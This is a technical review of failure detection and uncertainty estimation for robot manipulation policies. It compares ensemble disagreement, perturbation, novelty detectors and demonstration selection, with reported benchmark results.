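The program draws a few random starting chunks for each policy, which the policy refines in N steps, usually ten. At every step, the program also feeds the half-finished chunk to the other policy and squares the difference between the two predicted velocities, v₁ and v₂. It gives this square more weight when less noise remains, so a difference of 2 adds 1 to the sum at s = 0.2 and 16 at s = 0.8. It then averages the sums over the starting chunks and both policies' paths.

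VFD is largely unaffected by the choice between handle and rim because both policies continue from the same half-finished chunk. If the chunk is already heading for the handle, two policies that learned the same mixture will both continue towards the handle. Comparing separately generated actions would often pair a handle grasp from A with a rim grasp from B. The average distance for the white cup would then be 4 cm, even though the policies agree perfectly on that cup.

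### How well disagreement tracks success

The first experiment used SmolVLA, a small VLA with about 550 million parameters. Römer and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one base model on shuffled versions of the same 1,437 demonstrations, which covered 30 shorter LIBERO tasks and three of the ten long ones. They then added randomly chosen demonstrations of the long tasks over 15 rounds. Throughout, they compared the average VFD across each long task's starting scenes with the policy's success rate on that task. They repeated the experiment with another VLA, X-VLA, and with FastWAM, a policy that also learns to predict future camera images.

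The table gives rank correlations with the sign reversed, so 1 means success always falls as the score rises. The middle column shows a rival ensemble score that treats the policies' actions as normally distributed.

| Policy | VFD | Rival ensemble score | Spread within one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| X-VLA | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| FastWAM | 0.44 | 0.27 | −0.29 |

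VFD did best on all three policies, though its advantage over the rival method was small on X-VLA. For FastWAM, the spread within one policy was misleading because it tended to be wider on tasks where the policy succeeded more often. All of these correlations compare whole tasks, so they do not show whether VFD can identify which attempts within a task will fail.

Römer and colleagues used VFD as an alarm during rollouts. For each task, they set the threshold so that about 90% of a small set of successful rollouts stayed below it. They then ran three tests. The first was Push-T, in which a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, under the same conditions as in training. The second was LIBERO-Plus, which changes the cameras, lighting, layout and other features of the LIBERO tasks. The third used a real arm with unfamiliar objects in the background.

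| Test | VFD detection rate | VFD false-alarm rate | VFD balanced accuracy | logpZO balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 38% | 11% | 64% | 53% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 92% | 34% | 79% | 68% |
| Real arm | 60% | 13% | 73% | 70% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successes that raised no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. VFD averaged 72% over the three tests. The next best method, logpZO, which looks for unfamiliar observations, averaged 64%. The paper reports this difference as an 8-point improvement.

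Some results were weaker than the average suggests. In most of the Push-T failures, the two policies did not disagree enough to raise an alarm. On the real arm, VFD detected 86% of failures at placing a bowl on a plate but only 30% at putting a Lego brick in a drawer. Its alarms on the real arm also came late, on average about halfway through the time of the longest rollout, compared with 14% of the way through for logpZO. On a version of the accuracy measure that rewards early alarms, logpZO scored 64% on the real arm and VFD scored 58%.

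None of these tests required the policy to perform a new skill. The closest case was LIBERO-Plus with altered instructions, where the policy succeeded 6% of the time. The researchers left this case out of the failure-detection test because it had too few successes to compare with the failures.

### Choosing the next demonstration

If disagreement comes from missing data, demonstrating the situations where the policies disagree most should help the most. SAVE, the selection method that Römer and colleagues built on VFD, tests this. In each round, it scores the available starting scenes, averages the scores for each task to get U, and draws tasks with probability proportional to U^τ. If U is 1 for one task and 2 for another, and τ is 2.5, the second task gets 85% of the draws. An expert then demonstrates the drawn task from its most uncertain starting scene. The policies train on equal parts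 old and new demonstrations, which limits forgetting.

With SmolVLA on the ten long LIBERO tasks, 75 requests raised success to 67.1% using VFD, 64.0% using the rival ensemble score and 54.6% using random choice. Most of the gain over random choice came from picking the right tasks, and picking the scene within a task added little. Keller and colleagues repeated both this test and the correlation test, and found a similar correlation but a lower final success rate of 61.9%.

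VFD's lead over the rival score depends partly on τ. The researchers tried several values for each method and reported the one with the highest final success. At τ = 1, the rival reached 64.0% and VFD 59.2%. Push-T gives firmer evidence because the researchers were able to repeat the training ten times there. VFD beat the rival in nine of the ten repetitions, and its success over the last three rounds averaged 59.3%, against 54.3% for the rival.

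The three tasks on the real arm were placing a bowl on a plate, stacking a bowl on others and putting a Lego brick in a drawer. After 150 new demonstrations with either strategy, average success was 47% with SAVE and 39% with random choice, the next best strategy. Each evaluation used 30 attempts, so the 8-point gap is two or three attempts and could easily be chance. This result is weak on its own, but it points in the same direction as the simulations.

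### The price of a second policy

The extra policy needs training before the first comparison and again whenever the main policy changes. Keller and colleagues measured the computing time for SmolVLA. Over 15 rounds of SAVE, training the second policy and scoring the scenes took about 15 hours on a graphics processor, while a score calculated from the embeddings of a single policy took about 15 minutes. After training, scoring 500 starting scenes took 38.8 minutes with VFD and 0.8 minutes with the single-policy score. With a larger VLA, the second policy would need even more computing time.

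Running an alarm takes less computation than these figures suggest, because the robot can calculate VFD along the path that the acting policy already follows. Römer and colleagues measured how much time each version of VFD added in tests on a real arm, where SmolVLA took 170 milliseconds to generate an action chunk.

| Compared with | Flow times × samples | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
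| Three other policies | 4 × 8 | 78% | 251 ms |
| One other policy | 4 × 8 | 73% | 89 ms |
| One other policy | 1 × 8 | 72% | 49 ms |
| One other policy | 1 × 1 | 70% | 32 ms |
| A noisy copy of the same policy | 1 × 1 | 68% | 29 ms |

The method in the last row needs no extra training. The researchers made the second policy by adding random noise to the original policy's weights once. Accuracy was 2 points lower than with a properly trained second policy in the same setting. They had to add noise to the vision-language part of the network, because adding it only to the action expert gave at most 62% accuracy. With too much noise, accuracy was worse than guessing.

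### Shaking one network instead of training two

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, rely entirely on perturbation. They add noise to the hidden activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. If a layer turns its input h into Wh + b, adding noise ε to h gives Wh + (b + Wε), as if the layer had a slightly different b. Each perturbed version keeps the same noise throughout a rollout, so it behaves like one consistent alternative policy. They also keep the starting noise for the action chunk fixed. The uncertainty is the variance between the versions' action chunks, averaged over the chunk and smoothed over recent steps.

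They tested π0.5 on eight sets of LIBERO-PRO tasks, which move the objects or change the surroundings, with 500 rollouts in each set. In every set, five perturbed versions of the policy separated failures from successes better than five ordinary samples from the unperturbed policy. The average AUROC was 0.86 with perturbation and 0.79 with sampling. With only the first 70% of the allowed time, the averages fell to 0.79 and 0.73. In one failed rollout, the robot tried repeatedly to move a plate to its target. The sampled actions stayed consistent, so their spread did not signal the failure, but the perturbed versions diverged during the failed attempts.

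The worst results came from one set with moved objects, where perturbation reached an AUROC of 0.65 over the whole rollout and only 0.51 over the first 70% of it. However, the method needs only modest extra computation, since two perturbed versions did about as well as five on the ordinary long LIBERO tasks (0.869 and 0.871). It also works for policies that always return the same action for the same input, where repeated sampling would show no disagreement.

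A later version of the paper perturbs the weights instead of the activations and includes a test with a real robot arm. Lee and Har fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of putting a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup. Across 30 successes and 20 failures, perturbation had an AUROC of 0.86 and sampling had 0.80. A detector of unfamiliar observations scored higher, at 0.95, perhaps because novelty and failure are more closely linked when a robot has only one task.

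Neither version trains on failures, but both need a suitable noise strength. For the real arm, the researchers chose it using ten failed and 20 successful rollouts with the green cup. An engineer with no recorded failures would have to guess the strength, and the AUROC was only 0.40 at the highest strength the researchers tried.

### Wrong together

All of these methods assume that policies without relevant data will disagree, but networks with different weights can compute almost the same function. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports this for networks that process graphs, which started from different weights but made nearly the same predictions, even on shifted data where their errors grew. Disagreement may also shrink as models grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that separate random forests, each of which averages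 many decision trees, disagree less as each forest gains trees. If large networks behave similarly, a VLA with billions of parameters could have a smaller disagreement signal than SmolVLA.

According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), much of an ensemble's diversity comes from independent starting weights, while methods that stay close to one trained network produce very similar members. Römer and colleagues fine-tune both policies from the same base model because training several VLAs from scratch would take too much compute. Both policies can therefore inherit the same mistakes from the base model, and perturbed copies of one policy probably share even more of them. Two policies can also learn the same shortcut from the demonstrations, such as reaching for the usual spot regardless of where the cup is.

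Römer and colleagues reply that VFD tracked success about as well with two policies as with larger ensembles, which they take as evidence that the members had not converged. Keller and colleagues add that choosing demonstrations or asking for help may require only a correct ranking of situations. Even if two policies disagree too little, the score remains useful as long as they disagree most where the demonstrations provide the least information. Neither reply addresses cases where both policies make the same confident mistake.

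An experiment by Keller and colleagues may show such a case. They changed the instruction in the middle of simulated rollouts and tested whether VFD could tell the next 50 steps from the same steps of an unchanged rollout. The AUROC was 0.90 for a strong paraphrase, which leaves the right action the same, but only 0.63 for an instruction with "do not" added, which reverses what the robot should do. This is probably because both policies ignored the negation and carried on with the familiar movement.

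One remedy is to train the ensemble members to differ. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) proposes a single network with several output layers and a training rule that pushes their predictions apart, which takes much less computation than several full networks. But the output layers all receive the same internal representation. If the shared part of a VLA drops the words "do not", the output layers have no information about those words that could make their predictions differ.

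## How can a robot notice that a situation is unlike its demonstrations?

A robot can also compare its current observations with those from successful attempts, without using the policy's output. This doesn't require a second policy or recordings of failures, which are hard to collect because a task can fail in so many ways. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show six ways one policy failed at a single task, putting a square nut on a peg. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, ended up tilted in one of three ways, or never left the table.

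Most of these detectors use a network, often the policy's own image encoder, to turn the observation into an embedding. A formula or another network turns the embedding into a score, which should be low for anything that resembles the successful runs. Engineers choose an alarm threshold from the scores of successful rollouts. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses a similar approach to monitor surgical robots. The detectors differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

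### Distances between embeddings

The most direct score is the distance from the current embedding to its nearest neighbour among the stored embeddings of every demonstrated frame. PCA-kmeans, a version that needs less computation, keeps only the directions in which the stored embeddings vary most, groups the results into 64 clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre.

Ordinary Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, although a large change in one direction may be routine and a small change in another unheard of. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

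d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the current embedding, μ is the average of the demonstration embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together.

In an invented example, the embedding has two numbers, the sideways positions of the cup (c) and the gripper (g) just before the grasp. Each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The gripper follows the cup, so the two are highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula becomes d² = (c² − 1.8cg + g²)/0.19.

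| Situation | c | g | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup far to the right, gripper above it | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| Cup to the right, gripper to the left | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The misplaced gripper will close without grasping the cup. Mahalanobis distance rates it as more than twice as unusual as the cup far to the right, while Euclidean distance rates it as only half as unusual.

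The Mahalanobis distance can also mislead, because it measures everything from a single average. If half the demonstrators took the handle and half the rim, the average lies between the two, and the distance is zero at a point that nobody demonstrated. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem. The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. For an embedding of 512 numbers it has 131,328 separate entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a few dozen demonstrations. Some detectors therefore keep only the variance of each number and ignore the correlations. In the cup example, this "diagonal" version would give the same misleading result as the Euclidean distance, since only the correlation reveals the misplaced gripper.

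### Copying a random network

Random network distillation (RND) comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers used it to reward a program for exploring new places. It uses a target network with fixed random weights. Engineers train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's output on embeddings from successful runs. The score is the distance between the two networks' outputs.

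The target is an arbitrary function that the predictor is trained to match. The predictor can match it where there is training data but will probably get it wrong elsewhere. For example, suppose the target computes x² and the predictor is a straight line trained at x = 0 and x = 1. The line that fits both points is f(x) = x. Its error is 0 at the training points, 0.25 halfway between them and 6 at x = 3.

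When the input consists only of observations, disagreement between demonstrators about how to hold a cup doesn't raise the score, because each input has exactly one correct output. A predictor that is too small makes errors on familiar inputs as well, and one that learned to copy the target everywhere would make the score useless.

### Learning how common an observation is

A third approach estimates the density of observations from successful runs, meaning how often similar ones occurred. LogpZO, which was compared with velocity-field disagreement in the tests above, does this with a flow network. Many policies use flow networks to turn noise into actions, but Xu and colleagues train this one to turn observations from successful runs into standard Gaussian noise. For a new observation O, the robot follows the flow to a noise vector Z and uses its squared length, ‖Z‖², as the score. Under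 a standard Gaussian distribution, the logarithm of the density is a constant minus half of this squared length, so a longer vector means a less probable observation.

Even familiar observations have scores far from zero. If Z has 274 components, as in one of the simulated tasks, the average squared length of Gaussian noise is 274. An engineer therefore has to compare a new score with those of earlier successes.

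A related score, lopO, calculates the density of the observation itself. To do this, the program must also estimate how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space along the way, which is hard when an observation consists of hundreds of numbers. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) point out in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* that flow networks also often assign a higher probability to abnormal images than to normal ones.

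### Nine signals compared

Xu and colleagues compared nine such signals in their FAIL-Detect framework. The first stage uses only data from successful runs to reduce each observation, the planned actions or both to a single score. The second stage uses some successful rollouts to calculate the average score at each moment, and others to decide how far above that average to set the alarm threshold. Because the threshold changes during the task, a score that is normal while the gripper closes can raise an alarm while the arm is still approaching.

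Besides logpZO, lopO, RND and PCA-kmeans, the researchers tested two networks that estimate their own uncertainty, a measure of how curved a flow's path is, and a measure of how jerky the planned actions are. The ninth signal, STAC, checks whether successive action plans agree.

The four simulated tasks were putting the nut on its peg, moving a can, passing a hammer between two arms and assembling a frame. The researchers ran each task both normally and with a camera that shifted up 10 cm partway through. On a real two-armed robot, the tasks were folding a towel and wiping up a spill. The changes to these tasks included a person pulling on the towel, a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, and a green cloth where the demonstrations had only white and grey ones.

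The table shows how often each signal ranked first or in the top three for accuracy. The counts cover two accuracy measures per setting, and tied signals share a rank.

| Signal | First, simulation (of 16) | Top three, simulation (of 16) | Top three, real robot (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogpZO | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| RND | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| STAC | 3 | 6 | not tested |
| PCA-kmeans | 0 | 3 | 9 |

LogpZO was the most consistent signal. It took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step, while STAC took 1.45 seconds, which was too slow for the real robot. The rankings do not show how large the differences between signals were. Balanced accuracy was moderate even with the best signal for each setting, averaging about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. It would be lower with one signal chosen in advance.

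Many alarms made physical sense. For example, LogpZO's score jumped when the nut slipped from the gripper and when both arms dropped the hammer. However, the learned scores sometimes relied on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, and made little use of the camera images.

### Unfamiliar and undecided

A detector that flags unfamiliar observations will also flag changes that the policy can handle. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with FIPER, a method that raises an alarm only if the observations have been unfamiliar for some time and the policy is also uncertain about which action to take.

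For the first condition, FIPER applies RND to the policy's embeddings and adds up the scores over the most recent steps. A policy can often get through a brief unfamiliar moment, but its errors can compound over a longer stretch. RND worked much better on embeddings than on raw images, probably because the policy's encoder discards details that don't matter for the task.

For the second condition, FIPER measures action-chunk entropy. At each step, the policy generates 30 to 256 possible action chunks, depending on the task. For each future moment in the chunk, FIPER divides the space of gripper positions into cells and finds the share p of samples in each cell. It then calculates the entropy, −Σ p · log₂ p, and adds up the entropies over the chunk.

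Entropy suits this purpose better than the spread of the samples because it stays low when the samples cluster around a few clear plans, even if those plans are far apart. Suppose half of the sampled grasps are 4 cm left of the cup's centre and half are 4 cm right, with one group at the handle and the other at the rim. The standard deviation is 4 cm, but the samples fill only two cells, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the samples are instead scattered evenly over eight neighbouring 1 cm cells, with no clear plan, the standard deviation is only about 2.3 cm, but the entropy is 3 bits.

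A rollout can succeed even when one of these conditions holds. A larger block may look unfamiliar but still be easy to push, and the robot's actions may vary briefly because the demonstrators' actions did. Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested raising an alarm when either condition holds, using three kinds of threshold. Two change during the task, one sensitive and the other more cautious, and the third stays constant.

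| Alarm requires | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | sensitive | 92% | 35% | 78% |
| Either condition | sensitive | 100% | 95% | 53% |
| Both conditions | cautious | 72% | 16% | 78% |
| Either condition | cautious | 98% | 82% | 58% |
| Both conditions | constant | 59% | 13% | 73% |
| Either condition | constant | 93% | 57% | 68% |

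The tests covered three tasks in simulation (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and Push-T) and two with real robots (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table). The researchers changed the sizes or positions of objects to cause more failures. Balanced accuracy was as follows.

| Task | FIPER | Entropy alone | RND alone | LogpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 66% | 65% | 59% | 67% | 56% |
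| Stacking | 73% | 73% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Push-T | 71% | 71% | 55% | 55% | 58% |
| Pretzel | 85% | 82% | 72% | 65% | 65% |
| Chair | 96% | 80% | 80% | 92% | 50% |
| Average | 78% | 74% | 67% | 69% | 61% |

FIPER had the best average, and its alarms in failed rollouts came on average 30% of the way through the maximum time. But on the three simulated tasks, which had 300 to 800 test rollouts each, adding the unfamiliarity condition to entropy improved accuracy by at most one point. Nearly all of the gain came from the pretzel and chair tasks, which had 20 test rollouts each. The researchers also chose each method's threshold type and the number of steps to add up based on its performance on these same five tasks, which probably makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are.

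Because FIPER requires both conditions, it can miss failures when a policy is confident but wrong. For example, a policy that always reaches for the missing handle of a strange cup has low entropy, so FIPER would not raise an alarm however unfamiliar the cup looked. Römer, Kobras and colleagues also note that if the demonstrations vary a lot, entropy is high even in successful rollouts, which raises the threshold and can hide failures.

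### Asking whether an anomaly matters

Two systems from 2026 try to recognise harmless novelty by its meaning. Rolland and colleagues built FIDeL, which looks for anomalies and then uses a vision-language model to assess whether they matter. FIDeL divides each demonstration image into patches and stores the average and standard deviation of each patch's features at every time step. During a rollout, it matches the patches of the current image to the stored ones so that the total diagonal Mahalanobis distance is as small as possible. It repeats this for every stored time step and keeps the best match, so a robot doesn't look abnormal just because it works more slowly than the demonstrator.

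If too many patches exceed their thresholds, FIDeL sends the vision-language model a description of the task, the current image, the matching demonstration image and a heatmap of the suspicious patches. The model then classifies the anomaly as harmless or a failure.

The researchers tested FIDeL on BotFails, a dataset they recorded of ten tasks such as pouring coffee and sorting screws. It contains harmless anomalies, such as a person walking past in the background, and failures, such as a spilled cup. They also tested it on recordings of a learned policy soldering by itself. FIDeL's distance score identified abnormal images with an AUROC of 0.71 on BotFails and 0.87 on soldering, compared with 0.65 and 0.83 for logpZO.

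Those figures count harmless anomalies as correct detections. When the researchers counted only failures, removing the vision-language model reduced the share of acceptable soldering images that FIDeL did not flag by 23 percentage points. With the model, FIDeL detected 85.8% of the failure images and wrongly flagged 25.2% of the others. On BotFails, the complete system was 17 points more accurate than existing methods. The filter also dismissed a few real failures, and each query takes time, so frequent false anomalies would slow the monitor. A person steered the robot throughout BotFails, so its failures are staged and may look different from those of a policy.

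*RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) uses a vision-language model only before deployment. Its detector monitors the relations between pairs of objects, such as the gripper and the cup or the cup and the bowl. The vision-language model compares pairs of short demonstration clips and labels the clip in which each relation matters more and the clip that is further along in the task. Smaller networks learn from these labels to score each relation's importance and the task's progress, and the policy learns to output both scores along with its actions.

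During a rollout, a program picks out the objects, and an encoder turns the 3D points of each pair of objects into an embedding. The relation between each pair has its own RND detector, which also accounts for task progress. The system raises an alarm only when a relation has both a high unfamiliarity score and an estimated importance above 0.5. A toy in the background therefore doesn't trigger an alarm, and neither does the distance between the cup and the bowl while the robot is still reaching for the cup.

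Schneider and colleagues gave a robot arm 12 demonstrations each of placing a cylinder in a bowl, standing up a fallen cup and pouring a ball out of a cup. They moved objects and added clutter, then recorded 178 rollouts, of which 135 failed. For methods that need a single embedding of the whole scene, the table gives results for the more accurate of two ways to produce it.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
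|---|---|---|---|
| RAFAIL | 58.5% | 11.6% | 73.4% |
| Action-chunk entropy alone | 46.7% | 16.3% | 65.2% |
| PCA-kmeans | 24.4% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| RND | 37.8% | 20.9% | 58.4% |
| LogpZO | 69.6% | 58.1% | 55.7% |
| FIPER | 10.4% | 4.7% | 52.9% |

RAFAIL's lead over entropy comes mostly from detecting 79 failures instead of 63, as their false alarms differ by only two of the 43 successful rollouts. Removing the importance condition raised detection to 85.9% but also raised false alarms to 69.8%, which suggests that most of the unfamiliar relations in successful rollouts were irrelevant at the time. However, pouring went slightly better without the condition.

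FIPER fell from 78% in its own tests to 53%, so such results may not carry over well. The policy may be part of the reason. It represents the scene as many separate points, so the researchers had to average the points' embeddings or take the maximum to get the single embedding that several of the detectors need. Entropy, which needs no embedding, held up better. FIPER raises an alarm only when both conditions are met, so a weak unfamiliarity score is enough to suppress most of its alarms.

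RAFAIL cannot detect small position errors that fall within the range of successful runs, or force problems that do not change the visible geometry. It also needs successful demonstrations of the task it monitors, because it uses them to determine which relations are important and how they normally look.

### When every new task is unfamiliar

All of these tests concern policies for a known task, where "unlike the demonstrations" has a clear meaning. A general-purpose policy is regularly given tasks that nobody demonstrated, all of which are unfamiliar, even the ones it can do. A detector that flags every new task catches all the failures but also interrupts all the successes, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

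In the chair test, all 20 rollouts started with the chair in an altered position. PCA-kmeans flagged every one, although about two-thirds succeeded. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem on their real robot. When they set thresholds using only the familiar scenes, some detectors flagged every rollout in the changed scenes.

Raising the threshold helps only if successes in unfamiliar situations score lower than failures. In the FIPER tests, they did have lower RND scores on average when blocks or targets had changed. Xu and colleagues got better results by setting the threshold with successful rollouts from the changed scene. For a new task, someone would first have to watch the policy succeed several times, and a detector would then add little to what they knew about whether the robot can do the task.

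Novelty scores can also be too low. A robot that has learned to put cups on shelves and plates in the sink may be asked to put a cup in the sink. Nobody has demonstrated that whole task, but the robot has seen the cup, the gripper and the sink, so each image may still lie close to some demonstration. A score based only on images also starts out the same if the kitchen looks the same but the instruction changes from moving a jar to unscrewing its lid. The FIPER tests used image embeddings, and Römer, Kobras and colleagues describe FIPER's use with language as an untested hypothesis.

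## Does being far from the demonstrations mean the skill will fail?

Distance from the demonstrations makes failure more likely, but many unfamiliar attempts succeed. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, on ten simulated LIBERO tasks. In each rollout they changed one thing: the background, camera, wording, lighting, image noise, object layout or the robot's starting pose. The policy succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 changed rollouts. Failure rates ranged from 27.5% with a new layout to 77.5% with a moved camera, and every combination of task and type of change produced both successes and failures.

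The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise changed inputs from the first image and the instruction. It flagged 1,184 of the changed rollouts, of which 51% failed, compared with 21% of the 216 it missed. Unfamiliarity therefore helps somewhat in predicting failure. However, using the flag as a failure alarm would have caught 93% of the failures but also interrupted 77% of the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 58%.

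### Measuring distance inside one policy

Keller and colleagues examined the link between unfamiliarity and failure in more detail, using SmolVLA on the ten long LIBERO tasks. They applied Gaussian-process variance, which measures missing data in simple motion models, to the embeddings of a trained policy. They call the result a kernel-variance head (a head is a small component attached to a larger network).

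To fit a head, a program runs the policy once on the first observation of each training demonstration and stores the embeddings. It rescales them so that distances account for how their dimensions vary together, as the Mahalanobis distance does. The variance for a new observation is then close to 0 if its embedding is near a stored one and close to 1 if it is far from all of them. Fitting leaves the policy's weights unchanged and requires neither a second policy nor information about success or failure. With about 1,500 stored observations, it takes less than a second on a GPU.

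The researchers built two heads for the policy as a whole. The context head reads the vision-language part of the network, with one average embedding for each of the two cameras, one for the instruction, and eight numbers for the robot's state. The decoder head reads the action expert at the ninth of its ten steps, so its distances should depend more on what matters for choosing an action. The action expert always starts from the same noise. Neither head can tell two situations apart if the network gives them the same embedding, as it might for a cup with a handle and a cup without one.

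### Counting demonstrations does just as well

Keller and colleagues first repeated the test that Römer and colleagues had used for velocity-field disagreement (VFD), the score based on two policies. The policy's training data initially included demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks. The researchers compared each task's average uncertainty with the policy's success rate before and after ten rounds of adding randomly chosen demonstrations. The table gives the average rank correlation over three training runs, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

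| Score | Policies needed | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Context head | 1 | 0.77 |
| Decoder head | 1 | 0.75 |
| VFD | 2 | 0.75 |
| Rival ensemble score | 2 | 0.66 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 1 | 0.43 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | none | 0.82 |

The heads matched VFD with half as many policies, but counting each task's demonstrations did at least as well as any of them. Before the extra demonstrations, the policy almost always failed at the seven tasks it had never been shown and succeeded in 70–88% of attempts at the other three. Any score that separates these two groups will correlate strongly with success. If the three success rates were 70%, 80% and 88% and the other seven were zero, a score based only on whether a task had been demonstrated would have a linear correlation of 0.99 with success, but it would give no information about which attempts at a task will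 fail.

The result for action-chunk entropy supports this explanation. Entropy is not expected to measure missing knowledge, but the policy's actions happened to spread more widely on the seven undemonstrated tasks, which gave entropy a rank correlation of 0.64 with the demonstration count. Once every task had some demonstrations, the correlation fell to 0.21, while VFD's was still 0.82. Across the nine scores in the study, those that tracked the count more closely also tracked success more closely.

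A robot cannot use the count for a new task because the count is always zero. Putting a vase on a shelf and unscrewing a jar would both get zero, although demonstrations with cups and shelves help with the vase. A kernel-variance head needs no task labels and takes similar demonstrations into account, so it could in principle rank the vase task above the jar task. This test cannot show whether it does, because the policy failed nearly every attempt at all seven undemonstrated tasks, and there were hardly any new tasks it could do for a score to identify.

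Keller and colleagues also replaced VFD with their heads in SAVE, the method that chooses which demonstrations to request.

| Choice of demonstrations | Success after 75 requests | New demonstrations received |
|---|---|---|
| Context head | 65.7% | 75 |
| Rival ensemble score | 64.4% | 63 |
| VFD | 61.9% | 69 |
| Decoder head | 61.8% | 75 |
| Random | 54.7% | 46 |

All four scores beat random choice, but three runs are too few to rank them. A method could request a demonstration that the policy already had. The heads never did, because the variance of an observation drops to its minimum once the program has stored it. Part of their advantage over random choice may therefore come from avoiding repeats rather than from choosing more useful demonstrations.

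### The same start can end differently

A robot that already knows a task still has to judge whether it is likely to fail from a particular starting scene. To test this, Keller and colleagues ran the policy three times from each of 50 starting scenes per task, changing only the random seed. They then measured how well each score, calculated from the first observation, separated failures from successes within a task. After ten rounds of added demonstrations, the AUROC was 0.61 for the decoder head, 0.57 for the context head and 0.55 for VFD, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

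One reason is that the policy often succeeded on some attempts and failed on others from the same start. This variation between repeated attempts accounted for 44% of the variance in success. Consistent differences between starting scenes of the same task accounted for 20–25%, and differences between tasks for most of the rest. A score based on the first observation is the same for all three attempts from a given start, so it cannot predict which of them will fail.

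If a policy had an 80% chance of success from half of a task's starting scenes and a 20% chance from the other half, even a forecaster that knew these chances exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.80. The differences between scenes would explain 36% of the variance within the task, close to the share of about a third in the experiment. Random variation therefore limits how accurate any forecast made before the robot moves can be, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.61 and a perfect score.

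The two kinds of score also pick out different scenes. Before the added demonstrations, the context head and VFD had a rank correlation of 0.81 across all starting scenes, but only 0.25–0.27 within tasks. Outcomes varied too much for Keller and colleagues to determine which score was more useful for choosing scenes.

Predictions of failure can improve during the attempt. Zhu and colleagues predicted failure from the type of change, the robot's actions and the policy's internal state, and updated the prediction after each action. Over the 1,400 changed rollouts, the prediction's AUROC rose from 0.69 after ten actions to 0.85 after 60.

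### Which part of the input is new

LIBERO's standard starting scenes differ little within a task, so Keller and colleagues introduced larger changes. They trained new policies on demonstrations of all ten tasks and fitted the heads to every tenth frame, about 10,000 observations in total. They also fitted separate heads to the scene camera, the wrist camera, the instruction and the robot's state, using each input as it is before the network combines it with the others. The AUROC in the next table measures how well a score separates changed starting scenes from unchanged ones, whether or not the change causes a failure.

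| Change | Scene camera | Wrist camera | Instruction | Robot state | Decoder head | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong paraphrase | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Scene camera shifted by 4 cm and turned by 6° | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
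| Reported hand position wrong by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Instruction names objects that are absent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The separate heads can show which input is unfamiliar, and they sometimes detect a change that the whole-policy scores mostly miss, such as the wrong hand position. A robot might use this information to decide whether to ask someone to check the wrist camera or rephrase the instruction, although the researchers did not test this.

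The last row pairs an instruction with a scene in which no policy could carry it out. Each is familiar to the policy by itself, so none of the four separate heads can detect the mismatch. Heads that read the embeddings after the network has mixed the inputs do respond to it, which addresses a weakness of detectors that look only at images. However, the test does not show whether a head could tell an impossible combination from a new but feasible one, such as putting the cup in the sink.

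The separate instruction head has a similar limit, because it responds to unfamiliar wording whether or not the new words call for different behaviour. When the researchers added "do not" to the instruction during a rollout, the head detected the change with an AUROC of 1.00, while VFD mostly missed it. But the head also scored 1.00 on a paraphrase that left the right action unchanged.

### Harmless novelty and harmful small changes

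Changes to the starting scene that were easier to detect generally reduced success more, with a rank correlation of 0.75–0.79 for the two whole-policy heads and VFD. However, among the changes that the decoder head detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Some changes that it detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40 points. This is plausible because moving an object may alter little of the image but require a different movement. Mild image noise raised the wrist-camera head's score without any measured loss of success.

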